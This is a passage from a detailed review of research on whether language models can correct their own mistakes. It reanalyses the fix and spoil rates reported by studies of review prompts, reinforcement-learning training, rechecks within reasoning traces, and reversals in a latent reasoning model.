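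One of their results looks like good evidence of judgment, but it probably reflects an unlucky first attempt. On 200 CommonSenseQA questions, GPT-4 fixed seven wrong answers and made no right answers wrong, which raised its accuracy from 81 to 84.5 percent. But its answers varied a lot from run to run, even at temperature zero. At temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2, its first answers scored between 84.5 and 86.5 percent, and review changed accuracy by at most half a point. Answering again without review would probably have raised the 81 percent too.

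Liu and colleagues explain self-correction by comparing it to *chain-of-thought prompting*, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This explanation doesn't require the model to notice errors. In one test, GPT-3.5 was first asked to answer without reasoning, then reasoned during the review. Its accuracy rose from 75.35 to 75.92 percent, the same score it got when it reasoned from the start without a review. If this explanation is right, a model may benefit from reviewing its work even though it can't judge its answers, and the two papers' titles don't really conflict.

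### What counts as a fair test

A review can also appear to help because the first prompt was unclear. Huang and colleagues found an example in an earlier paper, in which the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't make clear that the text had to include all of them, but the review prompt told the model to identify any that were missing. In Huang and colleagues' replication, the review raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When they stated the full requirement in the first prompt, the first answers covered 81.8 percent, and the same review lowered this to 75.1 percent.

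*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, turns this into a general standard. A test of whether a model can improve its answers must start from the best answers it can give with the same information. Kamoi and colleagues call a test unfair if, for example, the model can use a search engine only while revising. A test that uses the answer key is unrealistic because someone with the answers doesn't need the model.

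Kamoi and colleagues applied this standard to work published up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone produces successful self-correction in general tasks. The exceptions were tasks especially suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running a program, and after training on large amounts of data. They identify the feedback a model gives itself as the bottleneck. This fits with Tyen and colleagues' finding that models corrected mistakes better when they were given the locations of the mistakes.

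The same standard casts doubt on the largest gain in Liu and colleagues' study. With the neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-14B improved from 74.5 to 88.6 percent on GSM8K. But its first answers scored nearly 11 points below those of the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which got 85.2 percent. That is an odd result for the larger model, and weak first answers could account for most of its improvement.

### Is checking easier than solving?

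Much of the early optimism about self-correction rested on the idea that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding one. If so, a model could fail to solve a problem and still reject its own bad solution, which would also answer Huang and colleagues' puzzle.

Some problems clearly take less work to check than to solve. Graph coloring means coloring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a color. Finding a coloring can take a very long search, but anyone can check one by looking at each link in turn. Stechly and colleagues argue in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) that checking need not be easier for a language model. Checking is easier for a procedure that inspects every link, but a model can write that a coloring is valid without doing so. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) used graph coloring to test claims that repeated prompting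 improves reasoning, and Kamoi and colleagues list the outcome among the negative results.

Many other problems have no quick check. *MatSciBench* points out that checking a materials-science solution often takes nearly the same knowledge and numerical care as producing it. In the paper's tests, five non-reasoning models reviewed their own answers to text-only questions and made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Since about two thirds of the first answers were right, the models spoiled roughly 10 percent of their right answers and fixed roughly 14 percent of their wrong ones. To break even, they would have had to fix wrong answers at about twice the rate at which they spoiled right ones.

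When a model changed a right answer to a wrong one, the main cause in 70 percent of cases was a criticism of something that was not wrong. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had repeated it in 56 percent of cases and switched to a different wrong answer in 28 percent. Counting those switches, the models changed almost 40 percent of their wrong answers and only about 10 percent of their right ones, yet accuracy fell. Some of the difference between these two rates would also have appeared if the models had simply solved each question again.

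### Training a model to correct itself

Prompting shows only what a model does with the skills it already has. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train self-correction directly. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6 percent on the MATH benchmark with its first answers and 41.4 percent after a prompt that began, "There might be an error in the solution above". Liu and colleagues would call this a biased prompt, so the second score may understate what the model could already do.

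Training on examples of corrections didn't solve the problem. In one version, the model learned to leave every answer alone, so it neither fixed wrong answers nor spoiled right ones. Another difficulty was that the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting the new ones it produced itself.

Kumar and colleagues had more success with a method called SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The first stage rewards better second answers while keeping first answers close to those the model gave before training. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first. Without measures like these, the model tends to learn to give its best answer first and then barely change it.

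After training, the share of wrong answers that the model corrected on review rose from about 10 to 14.5 percent, and the share of right answers that it changed to wrong ones fell from 30 to about 2 percent. Review had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and now raised it by 4.4. Almost all of this 15.6-point improvement came from spoiling fewer right answers. Spoiled answers fell from 15.8 to 1.4 percent of all problems, while corrected answers rose only from 4.6 to about 5.8 percent.

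The trained model fixed more of its wrong answers, so it had not merely become reluctant to change them. Either it got better at choosing which answers to change, or its second attempts improved. The training directly rewarded better second attempts, so these explanations are hard to separate. In one published example, the model first gives the remainder of 192 divided by 7 as 1. In its second solution, it simplifies the product first and gets the correct remainder, 3, without mentioning a mistake. It may have detected the mistake, or it may just have solved the problem again.

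The warning about high correction rates in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* comes from a test of a later training method. The method shows the model a wrong step and trains it to prefer flagging and fixing the step over carrying on. All four methods in the comparison below started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 50.4 percent on MATH before this training:

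| Method | Wrong steps flagged | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LEMMA | 49.9% | 48.5% |
| S²R | 54.6% | 48.7% |
| New method | 33.2% | 51.0% |
| New method with explanations | 35.9% | 51.7% |

The two methods that caught the most errors left the model less accurate than it was at the start. This may be because they taught it to follow a template for corrections, so it also "corrected" good work. If so, its false-alarm rate would be high, but this comparison doesn't include that rate.

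### Newer models, and puzzles that are easy to check

The most positive recent results come from Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They deliberately chose tasks on which a second look might help even a model with limited judgment. They tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model, all at temperature zero. The Gemini Pro model was Gemini 3 Pro on some tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on others, because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro partway through the study.

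The tasks were:

- SAT, a type of logic puzzle in which the model has to make each variable true or false so that every condition in a list holds. One example has 19 variables and 40 conditions.
- BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, some multiple-choice and some with short written answers.
- Multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge.
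- Three word games: Wordle, Hangman and Codenames.

Self-correction produced a statistically significant gain on every benchmark when results were pooled across models. Scores rose in 31 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gains were on SAT, where Mistral Large went from 34.6 to 65.0 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6 to 93.6, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97 to 100.

Stav and colleagues report fixed and spoiled answers as shares of all questions. Dividing by the number of wrong and right first answers gives a rather different picture. In each cell of this table, the first number is the percentage of wrong answers that the model fixed, and the second is the percentage of right answers that it spoiled:

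| | SAT | BBEH, short answer | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50 / 6 | 15 / 24 | 12 / 35 | 10 / 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74 / 0 | 14 / 24 | 20 / 38 | 12 / 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68 / 1 | 22 / 7 | 11 / 8 | 17 / 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 57 / 1 | 24 / 25 | 27 / 23 | 19 / 52 |
| Gemini Pro | 100 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 25 / 3 | 16 / 27 |

On SAT, every model fixed at least half of its wrong answers and changed very few right answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed about three quarters of its wrong answers and kept all 177 of its right ones. If it had solved the problems again from scratch, it would probably have lost some of those right answers and ended with about the same accuracy. These results are the strongest evidence of selective revision in the dispute so far.

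Even here, though, only the review prompt told the model to go through the conditions one by one. Some of the gain might disappear if the first prompt included the same instruction. But the model would then be checking its work before giving its first answer, so a smaller gain would not show that the checks were useless.

A more serious objection to the BBEH results is that the first prompt asked for only a letter or a short answer, while the revision prompt let the model think step by step. In a very similar case, Liu and colleagues found that review only supplied the missing reasoning. Stav and colleagues say they checked their prompts for fairness, but they checked whether the review added information about the task, not whether it gave the model more freedom to reason.

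Differences between tasks in BBEH partly fit this objection. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate the 23 tasks on how much reasoning they required and how easy their answers were to check. Average gains were larger on tasks that needed more reasoning (a correlation of 0.54), as we would expect if revision mainly provided room to reason. But gains were also larger on tasks whose answers were easier to check (0.65), which supports their own explanation. The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on zebra puzzles, which the two models rated as needing the most reasoning but harder than average to check.

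On HLE, all five models improved from a low starting accuracy, although each changed a larger share of its right answers to wrong ones than of its wrong answers to right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rose from 34.2 to 35.4 percent while fixing 16 percent of its wrong answers and spoiling 27 percent of its right ones. The published percentages match 17 fixed and 15 spoiled answers out of 161 questions, a net gain of two.

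This doesn't mean the models were more likely to change right answers than wrong ones. They may have changed many wrong answers to other wrong answers, and the published figures don't separate those from wrong answers that stayed the same. The weaker models also got only 10 to 17 percent of the questions right at first. Many of those answers may have been lucky guesses, and a second guess would usually be wrong.

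The word games show that frequent revision can accompany either a higher or a lower score. In Codenames, where the model gives a one-word clue to help a partner identify certain words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7 percent of its clues and its score fell, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85.0 percent and its score rose. Small score differences in these games also need caution, because Mistral Large's average Wordle score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though its revision rate was 0.0 percent. Something other than revision must have caused most of that drop.

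### Net gain and discrimination

"Can models self-correct?" combines two questions, whether accuracy rises after revision (net gain) and whether the model tells its wrong answers from its right ones (discrimination). The disagreement over net gain is now fairly narrow. Models can improve their answers without outside feedback, and Stav and colleagues' SAT results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that they can't. Models can also make their answers worse, especially when they start with high accuracy or a prompt hints at a mistake. Researchers still dispute how much of the gain would remain if the first attempt had equally good instructions and the same amount of computation. Stav and colleagues left comparisons with repeated sampling and voting to future work.

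Whether models can discriminate between their correct and incorrect answers is much less settled. Huang and colleagues inferred from falling accuracy that they can't, and Liu and colleagues replied mostly with evidence of rising accuracy, but a change in accuracy isn't enough to establish either claim. The fix and spoil rates are better evidence, and on SAT they strongly suggest that models can discriminate. On the other tasks, the rates also reflect question difficulty, lucky guesses and the chance to reason for longer.

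It is also unclear how far this applies to revisions inside a reasoning trace, where the model gets no second prompt to look for mistakes. Stav and colleagues suggest that Gemini Pro gained less from review partly because it may already correct itself while reasoning. Their experiment can't test this because it scores only the answer the model gives after reasoning.

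## Checks that confirm the answer, right or wrong

Reasoning models also check their work without being asked, and they often keep checking after they have reached an answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this continued checking changes the answer. The researchers collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open-weight models, the largest being DeepSeek-R1-0528 with 685 billion parameters. The problems came from five mathematics benchmarks: Math500 (the easiest), AMC, Olympiad Bench, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

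### After the first answer

A separate language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace line by line and listed the candidate answers it found. Four people checked 426 of these candidates, from 100 traces, and accepted 94 percent. They judged only candidates the model had listed, so this figure doesn't cover any it missed.

Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a *reflection*. They sorted reflections into five types:

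| Type | Earlier answer | Next answer |
|---|---|---|
| T → T | Right | Right |
| F → F (same) | Wrong | The same wrong answer |
| F → T | Wrong | Right |
| F → F (different) | Wrong | A different wrong answer |
| T → F | Right | Wrong |

The first two types are confirmatory, and they made up over 90 percent of all reflections. For most models, fewer than 2 percent of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up between 16.8 and 47.8 percent of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. (The token averages in the paper's appendix imply a slightly lower range, about 15 to 41 percent.)

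The confirmatory share is probably too high, because the extractor was instructed to record an answer every time it appeared, even if a line only repeated it. If a model writes "There are 369 pencils left" and then "So the answer is 369" on the next line, the second line counts as a confirmatory reflection, although the model checked nothing.

Training on traces with many reflections still makes models more accurate, but mainly by improving their first answers. Kang and colleagues took traces in which the right answer came up more than six times and made six versions, cut off after the first through sixth candidate answers. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version, using the same number of tokens. With traces written by Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the six-candidate version than on the one-candidate version. Better first answers accounted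 for 3.75 points of that gain, and later correction for only 0.3. With traces written by DeepSeek-R1, first answers improved by 2.65 points and later correction added 1.15.

Those training traces mostly showed models confirming right answers, so they offered little practice in correcting wrong ones. In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues varied the share of training traces that contained a successful correction from 0 to 100 percent. After a wrong candidate, the next one was right 5.0 to 5.9 percent of the time for Llama and 3.6 to 4.6 percent for Qwen, with no upward trend in either as the share increased.

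Imitating corrections may be a poor way to learn to make them, as Kumar and colleagues also found with Gemini. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports more success from training models to judge whether their own solutions are right. The trained models were better at continuing from partly wrong working to the right answer.

### Rechecks of intermediate steps

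*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined checks throughout the traces of four open-weight models. GPT-5 labeled each step as reflective or not, then divided the reflective steps into "rethinks", which change the method, and "rechecks", which test an earlier result. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of the total. In traces from Qwen3-8B, about 40 to 58 percent of the reflective steps were rechecks, and 85 to 95 percent of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

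But GPT-5 was instructed to label a check "confirmatory" whether it correctly confirmed the answer, missed a real mistake, or introduced a new one. A high confirmatory share could therefore mean that the model being studied was usually right, that it kept missing its mistakes, or some of both.

A human expert who labeled 1,000 of the steps agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7 percent of them (a kappa of 0.81). The agreement is good, but the expert used the same categories, so the expert's labels don't separate missed mistakes from correct confirmations. The expert judged that 54 of 482 rechecks, or 11 percent, corrected an error.

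Elsewhere in the same paper, the corrective share is much higher, at about 30 percent. Long and colleagues collected 10,000 past rechecks from older contest problems and had GPT-5 label each one as necessary, if it found or corrected an error, or unnecessary. The gap may be due to the different problems, the different labeling prompt, or the exclusion of unclear cases, but it is still a good reason not to put much weight on the exact figure of 85 to 95 percent.

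They also tried to stop models from rechecking. Whenever a small classifier detected the start of a recheck, a program inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points in the three models tested. So at least some rechecks were probably useful, although telling a model that a wrong result is fine could also lower accuracy by itself.

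A more selective version did better. It stopped a recheck only if more than 80 percent of the 30 most similar rechecks in the collection had been unnecessary. Average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points, while traces became about 8 to 9 percent shorter. A simple search for similar cases could identify many unnecessary rechecks, which suggests that models often recheck out of habit.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, call steps that merely affirm earlier work *self-affirmation reflections*. They noticed that the first word of such a step tends to have a lower probability than the first word of other reflections, so the model might as easily have continued without the step. They therefore blocked "wait" wherever its probability fell below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.7, the output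 of the reasoning model QwQ-32B shrank by 9.1 percent and its average accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. With a cutoff of 0.9, which also blocks more confident uses of the word, accuracy fell by a full point.

### More checking on easier problems

Two studies, by Kang and colleagues and by Long and colleagues, found more reflection on easier problems. Six of Kang and colleagues' eight models gave more candidate answers per trace on Math500 than on the harder AIME 2024. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 6.9 on Math500 and 4.3 on AIME 2024. In Long and colleagues' traces, every model had its highest share of reflective steps on Math500. If models checked their work because something was wrong, we would expect more reflection on AIME, where they make more mistakes.

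The pattern changes when measured in tokens, though. All eight models that Kang and colleagues tested wrote more after their first answer on AIME 2024 than on Math500. Qwen3-8B averaged 3,676 of these tokens on AIME and 2,345 on Math500. Models seem to confirm easy answers more often but more briefly, perhaps because an easy answer takes only a line or two to check. Comparing benchmarks also makes it hard to draw conclusions about errors, because the problems differ in many other ways.

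### A good checker would also mostly confirm

Most first answers are right, and a good check should confirm those, so checks that almost always confirm the answer may still be sensitive to error.

Suppose a model solves 100 problems and gets 80 right with its first answer, which is close to the average for five of Kang and colleagues' eight models. It then checks each answer four times and never spoils a right one. Compare three invented models:

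| What the model does | Confirmatory checks | Wrong-to-right checks |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects all 20 wrong answers at the first check | 95% | 5% |
| Corrects 8 of the 20 at the first check | 98% | 2% |
| Never changes anything | 100% | 0% |

With these invented numbers, even a perfect checker confirms 95 percent of the time, because once it has corrected an answer, its remaining checks confirm the new one. The finding that over 90 percent of reflections are confirmatory is therefore compatible with both perfect checking and no checking. The finding that fewer than 2 percent turn a wrong answer into a right one is more informative, because in this example it would mean that the model corrected fewer than 40 percent of its wrong answers.

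Kang and colleagues don't report the share of wrong answers that the model reaffirms, which is the number we want. They show F → F (same) only in charts that pool all reflections, so a wrong answer repeated five times counts more than one repeated once.

Their appendix does list the accuracy of first and final answers, which is enough to calculate a net figure:

net share repaired = (final accuracy − first accuracy) ÷ (100 − first accuracy)

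This is a lower limit on the wrong-to-right rate, because every right answer that the model spoils has to be offset by another repair. The results (in percent) vary enormously between benchmarks:

| | Math500 | Olympiad Bench | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 45 | 23 | 8 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38 | 13 | 2 | −3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67 | 28 | 9 | 2 |
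| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 34 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33 | 18 | 10 | 9 |
| Magistral Small | 50 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 67 | 19 | 3 | 4 |

(AMC is left out because some models got so few of its problems wrong that the percentages jump around.)

On Math500, DeepSeek-R1-0528 had 24 wrong first answers and eight wrong final answers, so it corrected at least two thirds of its errors. On AIME 2024, no model reduced its number of wrong answers by more than 9 percent between first and final answers. This doesn't show that the models reaffirmed all their other wrong answers, because they may have changed some to different wrong answers, or corrected some while changing about as many right answers to wrong ones.

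The Math500 figures may overstate self-correction. About 6 percent of the extracted candidates were faulty, and only 7.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's first answers on Math500 were wrong. If the extractor sometimes mistook an intermediate number for the first answer, a correct answer a few lines later would have been counted as the correction of an error.

In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. Accuracy on Math500 fell from 97.4 to 94.4 percent. By this rough measure, reasoning past the first answer cut the error rate from 5.6 to 2.6 percent, a little over half. But stopping early also lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on AIME 2024, where the accuracies of first and final answers differ by only 0.4 points. The detector probably stopped some traces before the model had settled on an answer, so this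 estimate has problems too.

Even when a revision corrects a real error, the model may have solved the problem several times within its trace and kept the most common answer, as in a majority vote, without detecting the error.

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found almost no useful correction after the first answer. DeepSeek-R1 fixed five wrong answers, all by changing the format, while QwQ fixed none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the checks largely repeated earlier steps. Format changes are probably a smaller problem in Kang and colleagues' data, because their extractor converted each candidate answer to the form the question required.

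A newer model, MiniMax-M2, may be better at monitoring itself. Chen and colleagues found that self-monitoring steps were associated with correct answers in its traces, but not in those of the earlier models. However, a model that checks more on easier problems would show the same association even if its checks had no effect.

Like any count that starts from the first candidate answer, these figures miss earlier repairs. There could have been many on AIME 2024, where Qwen3-8B wrote about three quarters of its tokens before that point. The mistakes that remain in the first answer have survived any earlier checks, so they are probably harder for the model to notice than its mistakes in general. If so, these figures understate how sensitive its checks are overall.

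### Why a check can repeat the mistake

One of the traces that Liu, Shen and colleagues use to illustrate self-affirmation shows how a check can go wrong. The problem asks how many ways there are to arrange three different math books and five different English books on a shelf if each subject has to stay together. In the printed extract, the model reasons that the block of math books can start in six positions. It multiplies this by the number of orders within each subject:

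6 × 3! × 5! = 6 × 6 × 120 = 4,320

It then writes, "Yes, that's correct."

The multiplication is correct, but the six starting positions are not. There are eight places on the shelf. If the math books start in the second place, one English book stands to their left and four to their right, so the English books are no longer together. Only the first and sixth places work, which gives:

2 × 3! × 5! = 2 × 6 × 120 = 1,440

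The model could redo the multiplication as often as it liked and would get 4,320 every time. To find the mistake, it has to question the number of starting positions or count in another way, for example by treating each subject as a single block and noting that two blocks can go in only two orders. (The extract omits parts of the trace, so the model may have abandoned 4,320 later.)

Redoing a calculation is a good way to catch a slip, as in the pencil problem, but not a false assumption. This may partly explain why models repair so many more of their errors on Math500 than on AIME. Wrong answers to easy problems are more likely to come from slips, and wrong answers to hard ones from a bad approach. But the model would also probably get a hard problem wrong again if it started from scratch, and the accuracy figures can't separate the two explanations.

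A model may also repeat its mistake without seeing its earlier working. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models judged the same wrong answers, including some of their own, without being told which model had written each one. After adjusting for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how easy each model's errors are to accept, all six had higher odds of accepting their own wrong answers than those of other models, by a factor of 2.32 to 8.53. For instance, a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70 to 90 percent of its own.

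Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models judge each other's solutions to problems in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more readily one accepted the other's wrong answers. Reward training made the Qwen models better at solving problems and more useful as judges of models from other families, but it also made them more likely to accept their own mistakes.

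Lu and colleagues propose another reason why strong reasoning models gain little from a separate round of checking: they have already checked their answers. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 percent of those from the DeepSeek models, but only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The remaining wrong answers would then be those that the model's own checks are bad at catching.

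Both of these studies asked models to judge complete answers. A check inside a trace might work less well, because the model can also see the reasoning that led it to the answer. *SVSR* (2026), which studied models that reason about images as well as text, offers some support. Checking an answer by solving the problem again was more accurate overall than assuming the answer was wrong and looking for a contradiction, but it was strongly biased towards accepting the answer. The second method gave more balanced verdicts. The paper attributes the bias to the influence of the earlier reasoning.

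Checks can also fail because they test only the most obvious part of a claim. In the bookshelf problem, for example, a model could easily confirm that the math books stay together and overlook the English ones. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested this on scientific claims written by others. When the main point of a claim about a chart was false, Gemini 3 Flash rejected the claim 87.3 percent of the time. When the main point was supported but a less prominent part was false, it did so only 60.6 percent of the time. Instructions to check every part made it reject more false claims, but also more true ones. This mostly reflected a change in its criterion for rejecting claims, rather than a better ability to tell true claims from false ones.

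The same ambiguity affects Chen and colleagues' attempt to improve reflection. They took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct itself and prompted it to reflect more fully. It then corrected 43 of them, so the model was able to fix many of the mistakes it had missed. But all 62 original answers were wrong, and a prompt that only made the model more willing to abandon its answers could also have produced many of those corrections.

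## Whether changing course improves the answer

Models sometimes drop a method or an answer and try another. In the largest study of these changes, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that traces with a change of course ended in the right answer less often than traces without one. This could mean that changing course does harm, or that models change course mostly when an attempt is already going badly.

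### Shifts in a million traces

Most of the traces came from versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained with reinforcement learning on three kinds of problem. They tested it on 500 mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark, 130 cryptic crossword clues, and 500 Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free one car. They saved the model at 20 points in training, and each saved version attempted every problem eight times at each of four temperatures, producing 723,200 traces. A larger Qwen model and a Llama model added another 320,000 traces on mathematics problems.

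To find changes of course, called *shifts*, a program first searched each trace for a cue such as "wait" or "scratch that". If it found one, GPT-4o judged whether the model had rejected or replaced an earlier idea, and doubtful cases counted as no shift. By this test, 6.31 percent of all traces contained a shift. The method misses any change made without a cue, and GPT-4o was given only the first 4,096 characters of the reasoning. On 20 traces, GPT-4o agreed well with the majority verdict of human readers (a kappa of 0.79). The readers agreed with one another much less (0.42), so even people find it hard to say what counts as a shift.

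In one trace, the model reached the correct answer after a shift in strategy. It had to find the smallest value of 1/a + 1/b + 4/c + 16/d for positive numbers that add up to 1. Its first approach gave infinity. It then wrote "Instead, let's consider another strategy", switched to a standard inequality and answered 64. The model's other seven attempts at that point in training all failed, and none contained a shift. But if one attempt in eight is right and one in eight has a shift, the two will coincide by chance one time in eight. All five mathematics examples the paper prints have this pattern.

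### Why the pooled gap misleads

Across all three kinds of problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right in 2.57 percent of traces with a shift and 16.44 percent of traces without one. The gap looks very different when we separate the problems:

| | Share of traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
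| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All three | 7.6% | 2.6% | 16.4% |

About 83 percent of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model solved roughly once in 4,300 attempts. Because of this imbalance, traces with a shift would have been right only about 5 percent of the time, against 16 percent for the others, even if shifts had made no difference within any of the three domains. The imbalance accounts for about 11 points of the 14-point gap in accuracy.

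On crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate than the rest, but some of those shifts may have been copied from the prompt. The prompt contains a worked example for the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish", in which the solver rejects a first attempt, reads the clue another way and gets INSOLE. The test included the same clue. In one published trace, the model repeats the prompt's correction almost word for word, including the label "wrong path".

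The mathematics results are more useful. The raw gap there is 18 points, but it still mixes easy problems with hard ones, so D'Aliberti and Ribeiro also fitted a regression with a separate term for each problem. This in effect compares attempts at the same problem. It reduced the gap to 8.3 points, with reductions from 37.9 to 8.3 for the larger Qwen model and from 17.6 to 5.3 for Llama. For all three models, more than half of the raw gap came from differences between problems.

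The 8-point figure is a better estimate than the pooled gap, but it is imprecise. In separate analyses of each temperature, the small model's estimated gap was only 0.3 to 1.1 points at the three lower temperatures and 6.2 at the highest. The two larger models were more consistent, with gaps between 4 and 8.4 points at every temperature.

The prompt may have made shifts look worse than they are. It told the model to repeat its steps if it spotted an error, but it also capped the whole response at 750 tokens, so a model that dropped a method halfway might not have had room to finish another. The effect could be especially large for DeepSeek-R1, which they tested with the same prompts. R1 was right in 54 percent of mathematics traces without a shift and 20 percent of those with one. Both figures are very low for this model family. In the data of Kang and colleagues, a later version of R1 gave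 only eight wrong final answers on Math500. (The shift rate for R1 is also uncertain. The main text puts it at no more than 0.25 percent in mathematics, and the appendix at about 5 percent.)

### A forced second attempt

D'Aliberti and Ribeiro also made models reconsider by adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step" after a response and generating again. The small model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent. The model changed 50,574 wrong answers to right ones and 23,500 right answers to wrong ones, and they conclude from these counts that the effect is "not merely random flipping".

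But about 217,000 of the 320,000 first answers were wrong, and only about 103,000 were right. Dividing by those totals gives

wrong-to-right rate = 50,574 ÷ 216,900 = 23%

right-to-wrong rate = 23,500 ÷ 103,100 = 23%

The two rates are the same. The model fixed twice as many answers as it spoiled because it had twice as many wrong answers to start with. The same calculation gives very different results for other models and problems:

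| | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 7% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

On crosswords, the second attempt made most of the right answers wrong and fixed very few of the wrong ones, but accuracy still rose slightly.

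The models may have been able to tell right answers from wrong ones despite these rates, because the counts leave out wrong answers changed to other wrong answers, and there may have been many. The gain in mathematics doesn't show that they could, because the second attempts may just have been better. The cue is also a chain-of-thought prompt, which can help whether or not there is a mistake to find.

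How to interpret the second attempt depends on whether the model could see its first response, which the paper never states outright. It says only that the researchers queried the model again with the cue appended. In a follow-up test, one cue was "Let's go back and check each step carefully", which would make little sense if the first response had disappeared. If the model couldn't see that response, it was making a fresh attempt with some encouragement and couldn't have judged its first answer. If it could, it had a draft to build on and room for more working. Either way, we would want to compare the result with a fresh-attempt baseline. The eight ordinary attempts at each problem would supply one, but d'Aliberti and Ribeiro don't report it.

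### Reversals in hidden states

More encouraging evidence comes from a model that doesn't write out its reasoning. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeatedly passes its internal state through the same layers before it produces a word. Because its training varied the number of passes, Huginn can answer after any of them. This let Cui and Ye measure the probability of each possible answer after each of 30 passes, without relying on cue words or a judge.

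The experiment used 260 four-option questions, each presented with its options in 25 different orders. One question was what starfish are classified as, given that they aren't fish despite the name. Huginn first spread its probability over all the options, then favored "fish", and finally changed to the right answer, "echinoderm".

Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes in a row and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32 percent of cases. In 72 percent of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The new answer was right in 52 percent of reversals.

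They also report that accuracy was 34 percent higher with a reversal than without one. This is presumably a relative difference, with accuracy of about 52 percent with a reversal and 39 percent without. A difference of 34 percentage points would put accuracy without a reversal at 18 percent, which is worse than guessing.

This is better evidence about the direction of reversals than a count of shifts, because it records which answer the model gave up and which it adopted. The most obvious bias would also produce the opposite difference in accuracy, since we would expect more reversals on questions with a tempting wrong option, and those questions should be harder.

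The study has an important gap, however. It doesn't say how often Huginn abandoned a right answer. The published breakdown covers only the three wrong options, which account for 72, 22 and 6 percent of the abandoned answers and so add up to 100. Either the model never reversed away from a right answer, which would be remarkable, or the breakdown leaves those cases out. Without that number, we can't calculate a false-alarm rate. (If only three options are possible, the chance level for the 72 percent figure is also 33 percent, not the 25 percent that Cui and Ye use.)

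The 72 percent figure has another possible explanation. If Huginn usually starts with the option that most resembles the question, then most of the answers it abandons will be of that kind, whatever causes the change. Later passes might improve the answer gradually, without the model ever detecting that its first answer was wrong. To distinguish this from error detection, we would need to know how often the model kept its first answer when that answer was right. Huginn is also a single small model that reasons without words, so its reversals may not work like those in a written trace.

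### Fewer backtracks in correct traces

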